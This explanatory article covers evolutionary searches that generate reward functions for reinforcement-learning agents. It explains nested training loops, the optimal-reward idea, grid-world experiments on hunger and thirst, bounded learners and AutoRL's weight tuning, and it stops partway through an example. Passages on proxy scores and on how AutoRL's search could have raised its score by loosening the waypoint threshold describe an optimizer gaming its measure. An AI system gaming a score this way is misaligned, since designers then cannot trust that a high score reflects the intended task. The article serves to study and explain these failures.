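# Evolutionary algorithms that generate the training goals of reinforcement-learning agents: how they work and how they fail

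## What does it mean to let evolution set a learning agent's goals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. People usually write the reward function, the rule that determines this reward. A smaller family of methods finds it by evolutionary search, a procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. The search generates many candidate goals, trains an agent on each, keeps the goals whose agents turned out well, and alters those to make new ones. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) traces the idea to 1991. In 2010, Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* noted that researchers had still largely taken the reward function as given.

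People who write rewards by hand already do something similar. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. In this process, a designer writes a rule, trains an agent, looks at what it does and changes the rule. Evolutionary methods automate this cycle. The designers still choose how to judge the results, but they leave the content of the goal to the search.

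### A hungry agent on a small grid

Booth and colleagues used a toy problem that shows all the parts. An agent is on a grid of sixteen squares with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. Its *state* at each time step is its square, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. At each step it picks one of six *actions*: move in one of four directions, eat, or drink. Eating works only on the food square and only when the agent is not thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, and hunger returns whenever the agent has not just eaten. The episode ends after 200 steps, and the designers want the agent to spend as many of them as possible not hungry.

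The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. The simplest one for this grid gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over the episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, so that the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is not hungry only at steps 10, 11 and 12 has a return of about 2.69 instead of 3. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which can be a table on a small grid and is a neural network on a robot. Training gradually changes the policy to favour actions that led to higher returns.

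None of this depends on where the reward values come from, so one can swap in another reward function and train the agent again. On the grid, a reward function can be as few as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many such functions reward the wrong behavior. If being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much reward as either of the two states in which the agent is not hungry, the best policy is to walk to the water and drink until the episode ends. Booth and colleagues discarded such cases and still had 5,196 reward functions to compare.

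They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on this problem, and 53% wrote reward functions whose best policy did something other than the task. The experts tended to judge each situation on its own. But the learning algorithm adds up rewards, so a small reward that the agent can collect on every step may outweigh a large one that it must cross the grid to earn.

### The two loops

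An evolutionary search starts from a *population* of candidate solutions. It gives each candidate a score, called its *fitness*, keeps the better ones (*selection*), and makes new candidates by changing one survivor slightly or combining two (*variation*). It repeats these steps for many generations. The search needs only the scores, so it can work without a gradient, a formula that shows which small change would improve a candidate. Reward functions written as program code usually have no such formula.

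Put the learning agent inside the scoring step and the result is a loop within a loop:

```
goals = initial population of candidate goals
repeat for each generation:
    for each goal g in goals:
        policy = a fresh policy, or one inherited with g
        train policy by reinforcement learning on g
        score[g] = outer score of the trained policy
    survivors = goals selected by score
    goals = survivors + variations on survivors
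```

A *generated goal* is one that the search proposes in place of a goal the designers would have written. The *outer score* is the measure the search uses to select among these goals. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves reward functions for simulated robots using two nested loops. For a reward function r, the inner loop searches for the policy π(r) with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The outer loop searches for the r that maximises J(π(r)), where J is the outer score and measures performance on the task, such as how fast a simulated four-legged robot moves forward. J is used only to select rewards, not to train the agent. Each round tests 16 candidate rewards, and a candidate enters a pool of five if its J is higher than the lowest in the pool.

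The result of a single training run can be misleading, so some methods average over several runs. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis test a reward function by placing an agent with no knowledge of its environment in a randomly drawn one, letting it learn for a whole lifetime, and counting the food it eats. They repeat this and use the mean count as the reward function's fitness. They evaluated 54,000 reward functions this way in a grid where food sits in boxes. The positions of the boxes varied between environments, so a reward function tied to one layout would have gained little.

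Each score requires at least one full training run, which may take hours on a realistic robot. Some searches therefore screen candidates with a quicker test first. *EvoNav* (2026), on robot navigation, first checks whether a candidate reward ranks trajectories in the same order as a set of simple rules (success first, then progress, then collisions), and runs heavier computation only on those that pass.

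Methods differ in what they carry from one round to the next. The pool of Chang and colleagues holds only reward functions. In *Habitats* (2026), by Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama of Google DeepMind, a surviving reward stays paired with the policy that trained on it, whose parameters are frozen, and only a newly written reward gets a fresh policy. In population-based training, a weaker agent copies the network weights and settings of a stronger one, perturbs the settings and continues learning. Researchers used this method to tune the internal rewards of agents in a three-dimensional first-person video game, according to *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023). Bai and colleagues call restarting learning from scratch Darwinian and inheriting learned weights Lamarckian, after Lamarck, who held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired.

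Restarting training with new weights each generation discards everything the previous generation learned. Continuing from inherited weights keeps that learning but changes what the score measures, since a reward may score well because of what the agent learned under an earlier reward in the same lineage. Only restarting tests whether an agent can learn from scratch with a given reward.

### Task, score, goal and behaviour

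"The agent's goal" can mean four different things here, and most of the ways these methods fail come from a mismatch between two of them. An everyday example shows how they differ.

A school wants its pupils to read with understanding, which is the *intended task*. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the head teacher uses a multiple-choice test at the end of each term as the *outer score*. She has each class try a different sticker scheme, keeps the one whose class did best on the test, and tries variations on it the next term. Suppose the winning scheme gives one sticker per finished book, which is the *generated goal*. Over the term, one pupil gets into the habit of taking the thinnest book off the bottom shelf, and that habit is the *learned behaviour*.

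The test is an imperfect measure of reading with understanding, because a pupil can get good at ruling out wrong answers. The sticker scheme rewards the number of books finished rather than answers to questions about them, and it won because classes that finished more books happened to get better marks. The pupil's habit of choosing thin books doesn't always earn the most stickers either. Thin books are the quickest to finish on the classroom shelf, but in the town library the thin volumes at the bottom may be in Latin, and a pupil who still reaches for them will earn fewer stickers than one who opens a few books first.

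The gap between the intended task and the outer score is an instance of what *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, calls the problem of specification, or conveying to a system exactly what its designers would like it to do. An outer score is nearly always a *proxy*, a measure that agrees with the intended task in some situations and departs from it in others. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) scores each candidate by training a policy on it to convergence and measuring how far the policy's behaviour lies from an expert's, so copying the expert's mistakes improves the score. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the program that proposes rewards instead of mutating its proposals. It takes the outer score from one set of problems and keeps a separate test set out of training, which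 helps guard against rewards that suit only the problems used for selection but not against a measure that is wrong on both sets.

These methods deliberately let the generated goal differ from the outer score, because if the best reward function were always a copy of the score, there would be nothing to search for. Barto and colleagues stress that their reward function is distinct from fitness. An agent's fitness is the amount of food it eats in its lifetime, while its reward may depend on whether boxes are open or closed. The search accepts any reward if agents trained on it eat more. A reward that closely matches the intended task but from which agents learn slowly will therefore lose to a less faithful one from which they learn fast within the training budget. Abrantes and colleagues also point out that when many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do,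 so an unchanged reward may suit the next generation less well than the last.

An agent trained on a generated goal may not pursue that goal. People most often overlook this gap because it is easy to infer an agent's aims from its reward function. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues against this inference. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the best policy for its reward, but only under stated conditions. When those conditions don't hold, the reward still shapes the policy during training, but we have to examine the agent to find out what the trained policy pursues.

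Some departures appear only when the environment changes. In the opening example of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. She didn't think of lava, so the reward leaves it out, and the robot drives through it. An evolutionary search would also fail to account for lava if none of the environments used for scoring contained it.

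### What the search generates, and what survives

So far, the generated goal has mostly been a reward function. In *Habitats*, the reward function is a short program that takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns a number. The rules of the environment do not change.

The goal can also be a target state. The agent's policy then receives a description of that state along with the current state, so one policy can serve many goals. A new goal needs no new reward program, because the reward depends only on whether the agent reached the target. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) studies agents of this type that choose their own targets, which is what "autotelic" means. The general name for a process that proposes goals, whether or not it is evolutionary, is *task-setter*.

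The search can also generate a whole task or *level*, one concrete configuration of an environment such as a single maze layout. Bai and colleagues describe a well-known example, POET ("paired open-ended trailblazer"), which evolves obstacle courses for two-legged walkers while improving the walkers. The designers' reward rule stays fixed and still defines success, so the search changes only the tasks the agent practises on. Generating a reward function changes the definition of success itself, which gives the search more freedom but also lets it fail in more ways.

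Whatever it generates, the search needs a rule for what to keep. Four are in use.

| Selection rule | A generated goal survives when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a given task | agents trained on it do well on a task measure fixed in advance | robot rewards of Chang and colleagues |
| Suitable difficulty | the agent manages it sometimes but not yet reliably | target states for autotelic agents |
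| Regret | the best return achievable on the level far exceeds the agent's return | mazes that are solvable, but not yet by this agent |
| Viability or diversity, no given task | an agent can learn it, or it adds behaviour the others lack | rewards of Bolouri and colleagues |

Under the first rule the standard is fixed, so a good reward function remains good as long as the learner and the environment stay the same. Difficulty and regret are relative to the current agent, so a goal that was selected earlier may be dropped once the agent has mastered it. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers methods that arrange goals by the agent's abilities in this way.

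In the last row, viability and diversity play different roles. Bolouri and colleagues keep a reward only if the policy trained on it earns more of that reward than every other policy in the population and more than a policy acting at random. A reward can fail the first condition because training time is limited, and a policy trained on something else might earn more of it. Diversity matters only after this test, when a language model uses how much the policies differ to pick which surviving rewards to vary.

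### Two neighbouring methods

Evolution can also work on policies directly, and much of the literature on "evolutionary reinforcement learning" is about that. The search then mutates the weights of the agents' neural networks, and the goal stays fixed. Bai and colleagues report that one such method, OpenAI ES, reached competitive results on video games and simulated robots with over a million policy parameters, using thousands of processors. The weakness of this approach, as Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, is that the search typically uses only total rewards averaged over episodes and ignores what happened at each step. On the hungry agent's grid, that means one number for 200 steps of experience. In the two-loop scheme, the agent learns from all 200 rewards, but the outer search has even less feedback to use because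 it gets only one number for an entire course of training.

The other related method is learning a reward from human judgements. People compare pairs of behaviours, a model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. This reward is judged by how well it agrees with people's preferences, whereas an evolved reward is judged by how well agents trained on it do by the outer score, even if the reward doesn't look like a sensible description of the task. Bolouri and colleagues give the cost of collecting judgements and the brittleness of the models fitted to them as two of their reasons for searching over reward programs instead.

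*REvolve* (2024) falls between the two. The language model GPT-4 writes and recombines reward programs, and people's preferences and feedback supply the fitness scores. Their judgement replaces J and affects the agent only by determining which reward programs survive. People do not label examples for a reward model to imitate.

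## Why can an evolved reward teach better than the task's own score?

If the outer score counts meals, the obvious reward function rewards the agent for each meal. Searching for another is only worthwhile if agents trained on it eat more than agents trained on the obvious one. Experiments in small simulated worlds have repeatedly found such rewards, and the best explanation so far is that these rewards compensate for the agents' limits as learners.

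### Goals that agents inherit

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. (Later papers usually date this work to 1991.) Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and agents that starved or took too much damage died.

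Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The *action network* was its policy and turned the agent's sensory input into a move. The *evaluation network* turned the same input into a number for how good the situation was. If that number rose from one step to the next, the learning algorithm made the last move more likely in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely. Learning changed the action network throughout the agent's life, but the evaluation network stayed as inherited. An agent would learn to approach plants if its evaluation rose near them. If its evaluation rose near carnivores instead, it would learn to approach those and would probably leave few descendants.

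Ackley and Littman found that populations survived to the end of the simulation more often with both learning and evolution than with either alone. But they reported no confidence intervals or statistical tests, and gave too little detail to repeat the experiment exactly. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran each variant 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps.

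| Agents with neural networks | Mean survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining learning with evolution again worked best, but it beat learning alone by only about 6%. Evolution alone did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps on average. This may be partly because the runs lasted only 2,000 steps, which left little time for selection. The form of the policy also mattered more than evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than neural agents that both learned and evolved.

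Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It flourished and later died out. In such runs, which lasted more than three million steps, they saw behaviours that agents had once needed to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually become inborn. They also described *shielding*. Once the inherited action network handled a situation well, a bad evaluation of that situation did the agent little harm, so selection stopped removing it. A population can therefore behave sensibly while the goals it inherits get worse. Selection preserves a good reward function only if agents still need it to learn something that matters for survival.

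### The optimal reward

Because these agents inherited their starting behaviour along with their goals, it is hard to say how much the goals contributed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. Their agents start life knowing nothing, and the only thing that differs between candidates is the reward function. They define the *optimal reward* as the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

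```
r* = the r in R that maximises E[ F(h) ]
     where e ~ P  and  h ~ <A(r), e>
```

A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all of that algorithm's settings. R is the set of reward functions the agent can use. P is a probability distribution over environments, and e is one environment drawn from it. The agent runs in e for its whole lifetime, learning from a reward function r in R, and h is the history of everything it observed and did. The fitness function F, called the outer score here, turns h into a single number. E[F(h)] is the average of that number over environments drawn from P and over any randomness in the agent's lifetime.

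F measures performance over the agent's whole life, including the early period when it performs poorly because it is still learning its environment, so rewards that teach quickly have an advantage. Because A appears in the formula, a reward function is optimal only for a particular kind of learner.

A later article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term *fitness-based reward* for the obvious alternative, the most direct translation of F into a reward for the agent. If R contains this reward, the optimal reward is at least as good by definition, because it is the best member of R. This guarantee doesn't establish how large the gain is, or whether a real search, which can only estimate E[F(h)] from a limited number of simulated lives, will find it.

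### Why a little thirst helps an agent eat

Singh and colleagues measured the gain in a larger version of the hungry agent's grid. Barriers with gaps divide its 6 by 6 squares into four rooms. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. As before, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Each meal satisfies it for a single step, so fitness amounts to the number of meals. Drinking earns no fitness.

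The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, of the discounted reward it can expect after taking that action there. After every step it moves the estimate some way towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, b)

where r is the reward it just got, s′ is the state it reached, the maximum runs over the next actions b, and γ is 0.99. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally it takes a random one.

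The search covered 3,240 reward functions, each with one value for every combination of hunger and thirst. For each of them, Singh and colleagues used whichever learning rate and rate of random actions gave the best result, so the fitness-based rewards didn't lose because of badly chosen settings. Many reward functions still beat every fitness-based one throughout the agent's life. This was the best of them:

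| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The apparent bonus for being thirsty in the bottom row probably means very little. Eating works only when the agent is not thirsty, so the agent is fed and thirsty at once only if thirst happens to return just as it eats, which it can't aim for.

The negative values in the top row encourage the agent to explore. Its estimates of how good each action is all start very close to zero. If a hungry step gives no reward, the estimates barely move until the first meal, and the agent has little reason to prefer one direction over another. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the estimate for any action the agent has tried soon falls below zero. Untried actions are still near zero, so the agent tries those next. Singh and colleagues suggest that rewards that were positive for a meal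 and zero otherwise did very poorly because they lacked this incentive to explore.

This effect can't explain the whole gain. The experiments also included fitness-based rewards with two freely chosen values, one for being fed and one for being hungry, so the value for hunger could be negative there too. The best of these rewards still did worse than rewards that took thirst into account.

Singh and colleagues call the difference between the two values in the top row, 0.04, the thirst penalty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive penalty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range around that value helped.

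A thirst penalty helps because it makes drinking improve the agent's reward on the very next step. An agent rewarded only for food has to discover that it must drink, walk to the food and eat before it becomes thirsty again. If the walk takes ten steps, the chance of arriving without having become thirsty is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even when the agent does eat, Q-learning passes the value of that reward back only one step at a time, first to the square next to the food, then to the one before it, and only after many trips to the act of drinking.

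Too large a penalty for thirst keeps the agent at the water. Suppose the agent received a reward of 0.5 when fed, 0.4 when hungry but not thirsty, and nothing when both hungry and thirsty. If it stayed by the water and kept drinking, it would collect 0.4 on nearly every step. Each meal would add only 0.1 to that, while each thirsty step on the way to food would lose 0.4, so the trip would hardly ever be worthwhile. Singh and colleagues found reward functions whose agents spent far more of their lives free of thirst than the best agent did, but those agents ate too rarely.

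The reward function can capture what the environments have in common, while the agent learns what differs between them. Water matters in every environment used in the search, so the search could build that into the reward. The water's position changes from one environment to the next, so each agent has to learn it. The agents trained on the best reward learned to go back and forth between the two corners.

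Part of the advantage, then, is knowledge that the search gained over many more steps than the agent gets. Trying 3,240 reward functions for a single lifetime each already takes 243 million steps, and a reliable average needs many lifetimes per function. The agent that benefits lives for 75,000 steps. If a designer wants one agent for one small grid, letting the agent learn for longer would take far less computation. The search makes more sense if many agents will use the same reward.

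### Practising with empty boxes

The other experiment uses the grid with food in two boxes, which are in two of the four corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step.

In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In another, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so it could not earn any fitness until step 10,001. The best reward function for the second version gave −0.05 in most situations where the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 if a box was half-open. Agents trained on it spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and they ate at close to their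 full rate from the start.

The table of values in the later article by Singh and colleagues shows why a fitness-based reward can't teach the agent what boxes are for before food arrives. The best such reward gave 0.5 for being fed and −0.01 for being hungry. During the first 10,000 steps, before there was food, the agent was always hungry, so it got −0.01 whether it opened a box or walked into a wall.

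Evolved rewards also won when there was food from the beginning, so their advantage doesn't come only from the experimenters switching off the fitness-based reward for half the agent's life in this version. With food available throughout, the best evolved reward gave a hungry agent 0.2 for a half-open box if the other box was open and 0.1 if the other box was closed. Agents trained on the best rewards ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. The size of the gain depends on the closing probability, which Singh and colleagues had picked to make running between the boxes worthwhile.

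As with thirst, the amount matters. Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often than the best one did, and those agents had too little time left to eat.

Psychologists would call opening an empty box *intrinsically motivated*, meaning that the animal does it for its own sake, and eating *extrinsically motivated*. Singh and colleagues argue that an evolved reward function has no sharp line between the two. It rewards both because both raised fitness, though eating did so more directly.

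### What if the agent had no limits?

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives a general explanation for these results. A designer gains from giving the agent a reward other than the task's own score if the agent is *bounded*, meaning it has a limited ability to maximise expected reward. The limit may be a short life, a poor model of the environment or too little computation to plan far ahead. A good reward function compensates for the agent's particular limit. For example, if an agent can't plan well enough to see the benefit of exploring, the designer can reward it for visiting places where its model is uncertain. If a bad model keeps leading the agent to poor decisions in certain situations, the designer can penalise it for going near them.

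One of Sorg's experiments varies the limit on how long the agent lives. An agent on another 6 by 6 grid can eat worms, each worth 0.04 points to the designer, or carry a worm to another corner and eat a fish, worth 1 point. A fish is worth 25 worms, but catching one takes a longer sequence of actions, and the agent loses the chance if it eats the worm on the way. Sorg searched for the best reward function separately for lives of 1,000 steps, 2,000 steps and so on up to 50,000.

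When agents lived for 25,000 steps or fewer, those with the best reward function got nearly all their points from worms. At 26,000 steps, a different reward function was best, and its agents mostly ate fish. The grid and the designer's points were the same, but the agents now had enough time to learn to fish and then benefit from it. Agents trained with the evolved reward outscored those trained with the designer's points at every length of life. The gap was small for shorter lives, rose sharply at 26,000 steps and stayed at about 450 points beyond 40,000.

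Sorg's comparison was also fair. Adding the same constant to all the designer's rewards doesn't change the designer's preferences, but it changes how the agent explores, for the same reason that small penalties were useful on the hungry agent's grid. Sorg therefore searched for the best constant at every length of life and compared the evolved reward with the designer's reward plus that constant. The effect of such a constant on exploration can't account for the whole gain.

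An evolved reward has no advantage over the outer score for an agent with no limits, which is consistent with this account. Such an agent knows which environments it might face and how likely each one is, and it can work out the best possible way to behave, including how much to explore. If its reward is the outer score, it will choose the behaviour with the highest expected score, and no other reward can improve on that. Agents with limits get closer to this case as they have more time to learn. Under standard conditions, Q-learning approaches the best policy for whatever reward it has, so an agent that learns from meals alone should eventually do about as well as that reward allows.

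An agent free of limits in Sorg's sense would need to maximise exactly what the outer score measures, as well as being very good at learning. Two things complicate this. First, Singh's agents discount later rewards, while the outer score counts every meal in full. With γ at 0.99, a meal 300 steps away counts for only about 5% of its full value to the agent. Even a perfect planner that discounted like this would make different choices from the ones the score favours, and a different reward could correct some of them. Sorg mentions that designers often judge agents by undiscounted totals but train them on discounted ones, because Q-learning needs the discount to converge in many environments. Second, the outer score may depend on things the agent can't observe, in which case the agent can't use the score as a reward.

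An unlimited agent trained on the evolved reward, with its thirst penalty, would give up meals whenever avoiding thirst earned more of that reward. At best, it would do as well as one trained on the task's own score. A reward function that helps a weak learner can therefore make a strong one perform worse, so a designer who improves the learning algorithm should run the search again.

*Potential-based shaping* adds rewards to the task's score without changing which policy is best. Sorg found that for some agents and environments, even the best reward of this kind does worse than the best reward of any kind. An agent that will never reach the best policy may do better with a reward that favors a simpler one.

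Most of these experiments use tiny grids, where researchers can exhaustively test thousands of reward functions. Sorg also found benefits in larger problems, including Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, but there he improved the reward by following a gradient instead of evolving it. His results support the claim that limited agents benefit from a reward other than the task's own score, but they provide little evidence about whether evolution can find one at that scale.

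### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In Singh's and Sorg's experiments, a program outside the simulated world scores every candidate reward and picks the winner. Animals' rewards evolved without such a program. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) returns to a set-up more like Ackley and Littman's, in which agents are born and die and no program ranks them. The agents move around a two-dimensional world, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to have a child and less likely to die.

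The reward at each step is

r = w_food · (food eaten) + 0.01 · w_act · (size of the movement)

A child inherits both weights, w_food and w_act, with small random changes, but its policy starts out random. The populations began with both weights near zero and ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. By the end of all five runs, birth and death alone had given nearly all agents a positive food weight, and most of these weights were above 4.

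The movement weight was more surprising. It became strongly positive in two of the five runs and slightly negative in the other three. One would expect a negative weight, like fatigue, because moving uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which have a random policy and have never eaten, to move around and find food. Later in life, the same reward makes them waste energy. If they are right, this is another reward that compensates for a limit of the learner, but they did not test the explanation separately and had only five runs.

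Their other experiments show when rewards evolve. With food packed densely into a small world, the food weight stayed low and the movement weight showed no clear trend. Kanagawa and Doya think selection was too weak because food was so easy to get. Rewards also barely evolved when food was always concentrated in the centre, perhaps because where an agent was born mattered more than what it learned. When the food moved from corner to corner, agents had more to learn, and the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs. On average, agents lived about as long and ate about as much as in the original world, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the change. In worlds that also contained poor or poisonous food, the weights for those foods were less stable than the weight for normal food. These results fit with shielding, in that selection shapes a reward only to the extent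 that the behaviour it teaches affects which agents survive.

The populations were also fragile. Kanagawa and Doya chose the rates of energy use so that the agents would survive, and when they doubled the energy used for movement, all ten test populations died out. An extinct population leaves no evolved reward to study, so simulations like this can only show what evolves in worlds mild enough for untrained newborns to survive.

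Agents in this simulation keep their inherited reward function for life, so a population can adjust its rewards to new conditions only over generations. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), agents keep adjusting their rewards as they live, and survival alone determines which adjustments were good. This lets a population respond faster when its world changes, but an agent's goal late in life may differ from the one it inherited.

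## How does an evolutionary search find a reward function?

The researchers who studied the hungry agent could test every reward function on their list. This becomes impractical when a reward has more parts and training takes longer. A reward with six adjustable numbers, each with ten possible values, has a million versions, and training an agent on one of them in a robot simulation may take half a day. The search therefore has to use the scores it already has to choose what to test next. How it chooses depends on the form of the candidate reward functions.

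| Form of a candidate | What people fix in advance | How the search makes a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the terms of the reward, such as distance to the target | changes how much each term counts |
| Program or formula | the inputs and the basic operations | replaces, removes or recombines pieces of code |
| Event table | a list of events, such as scoring a point | changes the reward for an event |

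### Weights on hand-chosen terms

Google researchers developed AutoRL so that designers wouldn't have to tune rewards by hand. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) used it to train a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a goal a few metres away without hitting anything, and to follow a route marked by waypoints. The robot senses obstacles with a laser scanner that covers 220 degrees, so it can't see behind itself.

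The outer score, which they call the true objective, is whether the robot reaches the goal or, in the second task, what share of the waypoints it reaches. The robot could train on this directly, but an untrained robot seldom reaches a distant goal, so it would get almost no feedback. The designers therefore wrote down several terms that give feedback more often and left their weights θ to the search:

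R(s, a) = θ₁·r₁(s, a) + θ₂·r₂(s, a) + … + θₙ·rₙ(s, a)

The search then works as follows:

1. Draw random weights for the first 100 agents.
2. Train each agent from scratch on its own reward for 5 million steps. All agents use the same learning algorithm and the same size of network.
3. When an agent finishes, measure how well it does on the true objective, and store this score with its weights.
4. Use all the stored scores to propose new weights, and start training another agent on them.
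5. After 1,000 agents, keep the weights with the highest score.

In step 4, Chiang and colleagues used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. As scores come in, it moves the distribution towards the weights that scored well and stretches it in promising directions. Each new proposal can only use results from agents that have finished training, so the number of agents training at once must be much smaller than the total.

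These are the weights it found for driving to a goal:

| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.446 |
| Distance to the goal | −0.333 per metre |
| Collision | −0.120 |
| Turning | −0.153 per unit of turning speed |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | +0.671 per metre |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 |

Few designers would penalize a collision only about a quarter as much as a single time step, but the robot has another reason to avoid walls, because it gets more reward at every step if it keeps its distance from them. In the path-following task, the search gave collisions a weight of −34.158 and time steps a weight of −0.0351, so the penalty for hitting something equaled that for 973 steps. A weight means little without the others, which is partly why people find weights hard to set by hand.

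Chiang and colleagues also let the search adjust how close the robot must come to a waypoint to get credit for reaching it, and they report that path following worked well only after they did so. But they define the true objective using the same distance, so the search could have improved its score by increasing that distance, even if the robot followed the path less closely. The final value was 0.37 metres, slightly more than the robot's width.

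After AutoRL finds a reward function, it runs a second search for the best network size. This search ranks agents by how much of the new reward they collect, rather than by the true objective used in the first search, so any flaw in the reward would carry over.

On the true objective in training, AutoRL's agents scored 0.90 for driving to a goal, compared with 0.54 for agents with hand-tuned settings. For path following, the scores were 0.56 and 0.26. The differences were smaller in three larger, unfamiliar buildings, where AutoRL's agents succeeded in 89% of trips to a goal and the hand-tuned agents in 86.5%. For path following, the success rates were 98.7% and 88.3%. The hand-tuned agents kept switching between forward and reverse, which lengthened their paths and made them drive where they couldn't see. These comparisons don't show what the reward alone contributed, because AutoRL had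 also chosen the network.

### Is it better to tune the reward or the learner?

A designer with enough computing power for 1,000 training runs could keep the usual reward and tune the learning algorithm instead. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) compared this with evolving the reward on four simulated bodies: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to travel and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each body had a standard reward with terms for progress, effort, staying alive and, except on the walker, hard impacts. AutoRL could only change the weights of these terms.

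Faust and colleagues ran the comparison with two learning algorithms, SAC, which reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, and PPO, which learns only from what the current policy does. They also used two outer scores, a simple task objective (distance travelled or height reached) and the standard return, which is the sum of the standard reward with its original weights.

With SAC, tuning the reward beat tuning the learning algorithm on all four bodies, under every outer score used. The gain was small on the simpler bodies but reached 489% for distance on the travelling humanoid. With PPO, reward tuning did better only on the walker and the travelling humanoid. Both kinds of tuning beat the default settings.

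As in the small grids, agents trained on reweighted terms earned more of the original reward (the standard return) than agents trained on that reward itself, even when the latter had better-tuned learning settings. But the comparison may favour AutoRL somewhat, because it had to find only three or four numbers, while the competing search had to adjust seven settings for SAC and eleven for PPO. With the same number of trials, a smaller space is easier to search well.

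The weights also differed between the two learning algorithms. For the travelling humanoid, with distance as the outer score, the weight on progress was about 2.7 times the weight on impacts under SAC and about 0.23 times under PPO. The best reward may depend on the learning algorithm, or many different weights may work about equally well and the two searches may have ended up this far apart by chance.

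The search can make progress only if the outer score distinguishes between failures. To stand up, the humanoid had to reach a height of about 1.4 metres, but few agents managed that. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or get onto one knee. A score that counted only standing would give all of these agents zero, so the search could not favour the weights behind the better ones. Measuring height solves this problem, but the choice of score still affected the result. With SAC, selecting for height produced an agent that rose steadily to just above kneeling, while selecting for the standard return produced one that stood up fully but then kept falling over and standing up again.

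The 2019 paper's method fits a statistical model to the weights and scores collected so far, then tests weights for which the predicted score is good or very uncertain. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't use mutation, and it is evolutionary only in the loose sense that a population of agents competes on an outer score. For a handful of continuous weights, such a model can make good use of every compute-intensive training run. It is harder to apply to computer programs, where a small edit can change the result completely.

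### Programs that compute the reward

*Genetic programming* evolves the program that computes the reward, so unlike a search over weights, it can add a term that nobody thought of. Its usual operators are mutation, which replaces part of a program with random code, and crossover, which combines parts of two programs.

Most random edits to an ordinary program stop it from running. Niekum used PushGP, which evolves programs in a language designed to avoid this. Each instruction takes its inputs from a stack of values and puts its result back on the stack. If there are too few values, the instruction does nothing and the program continues. As a made-up example, take this reward program:

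```
thirsty  -0.04  *
```

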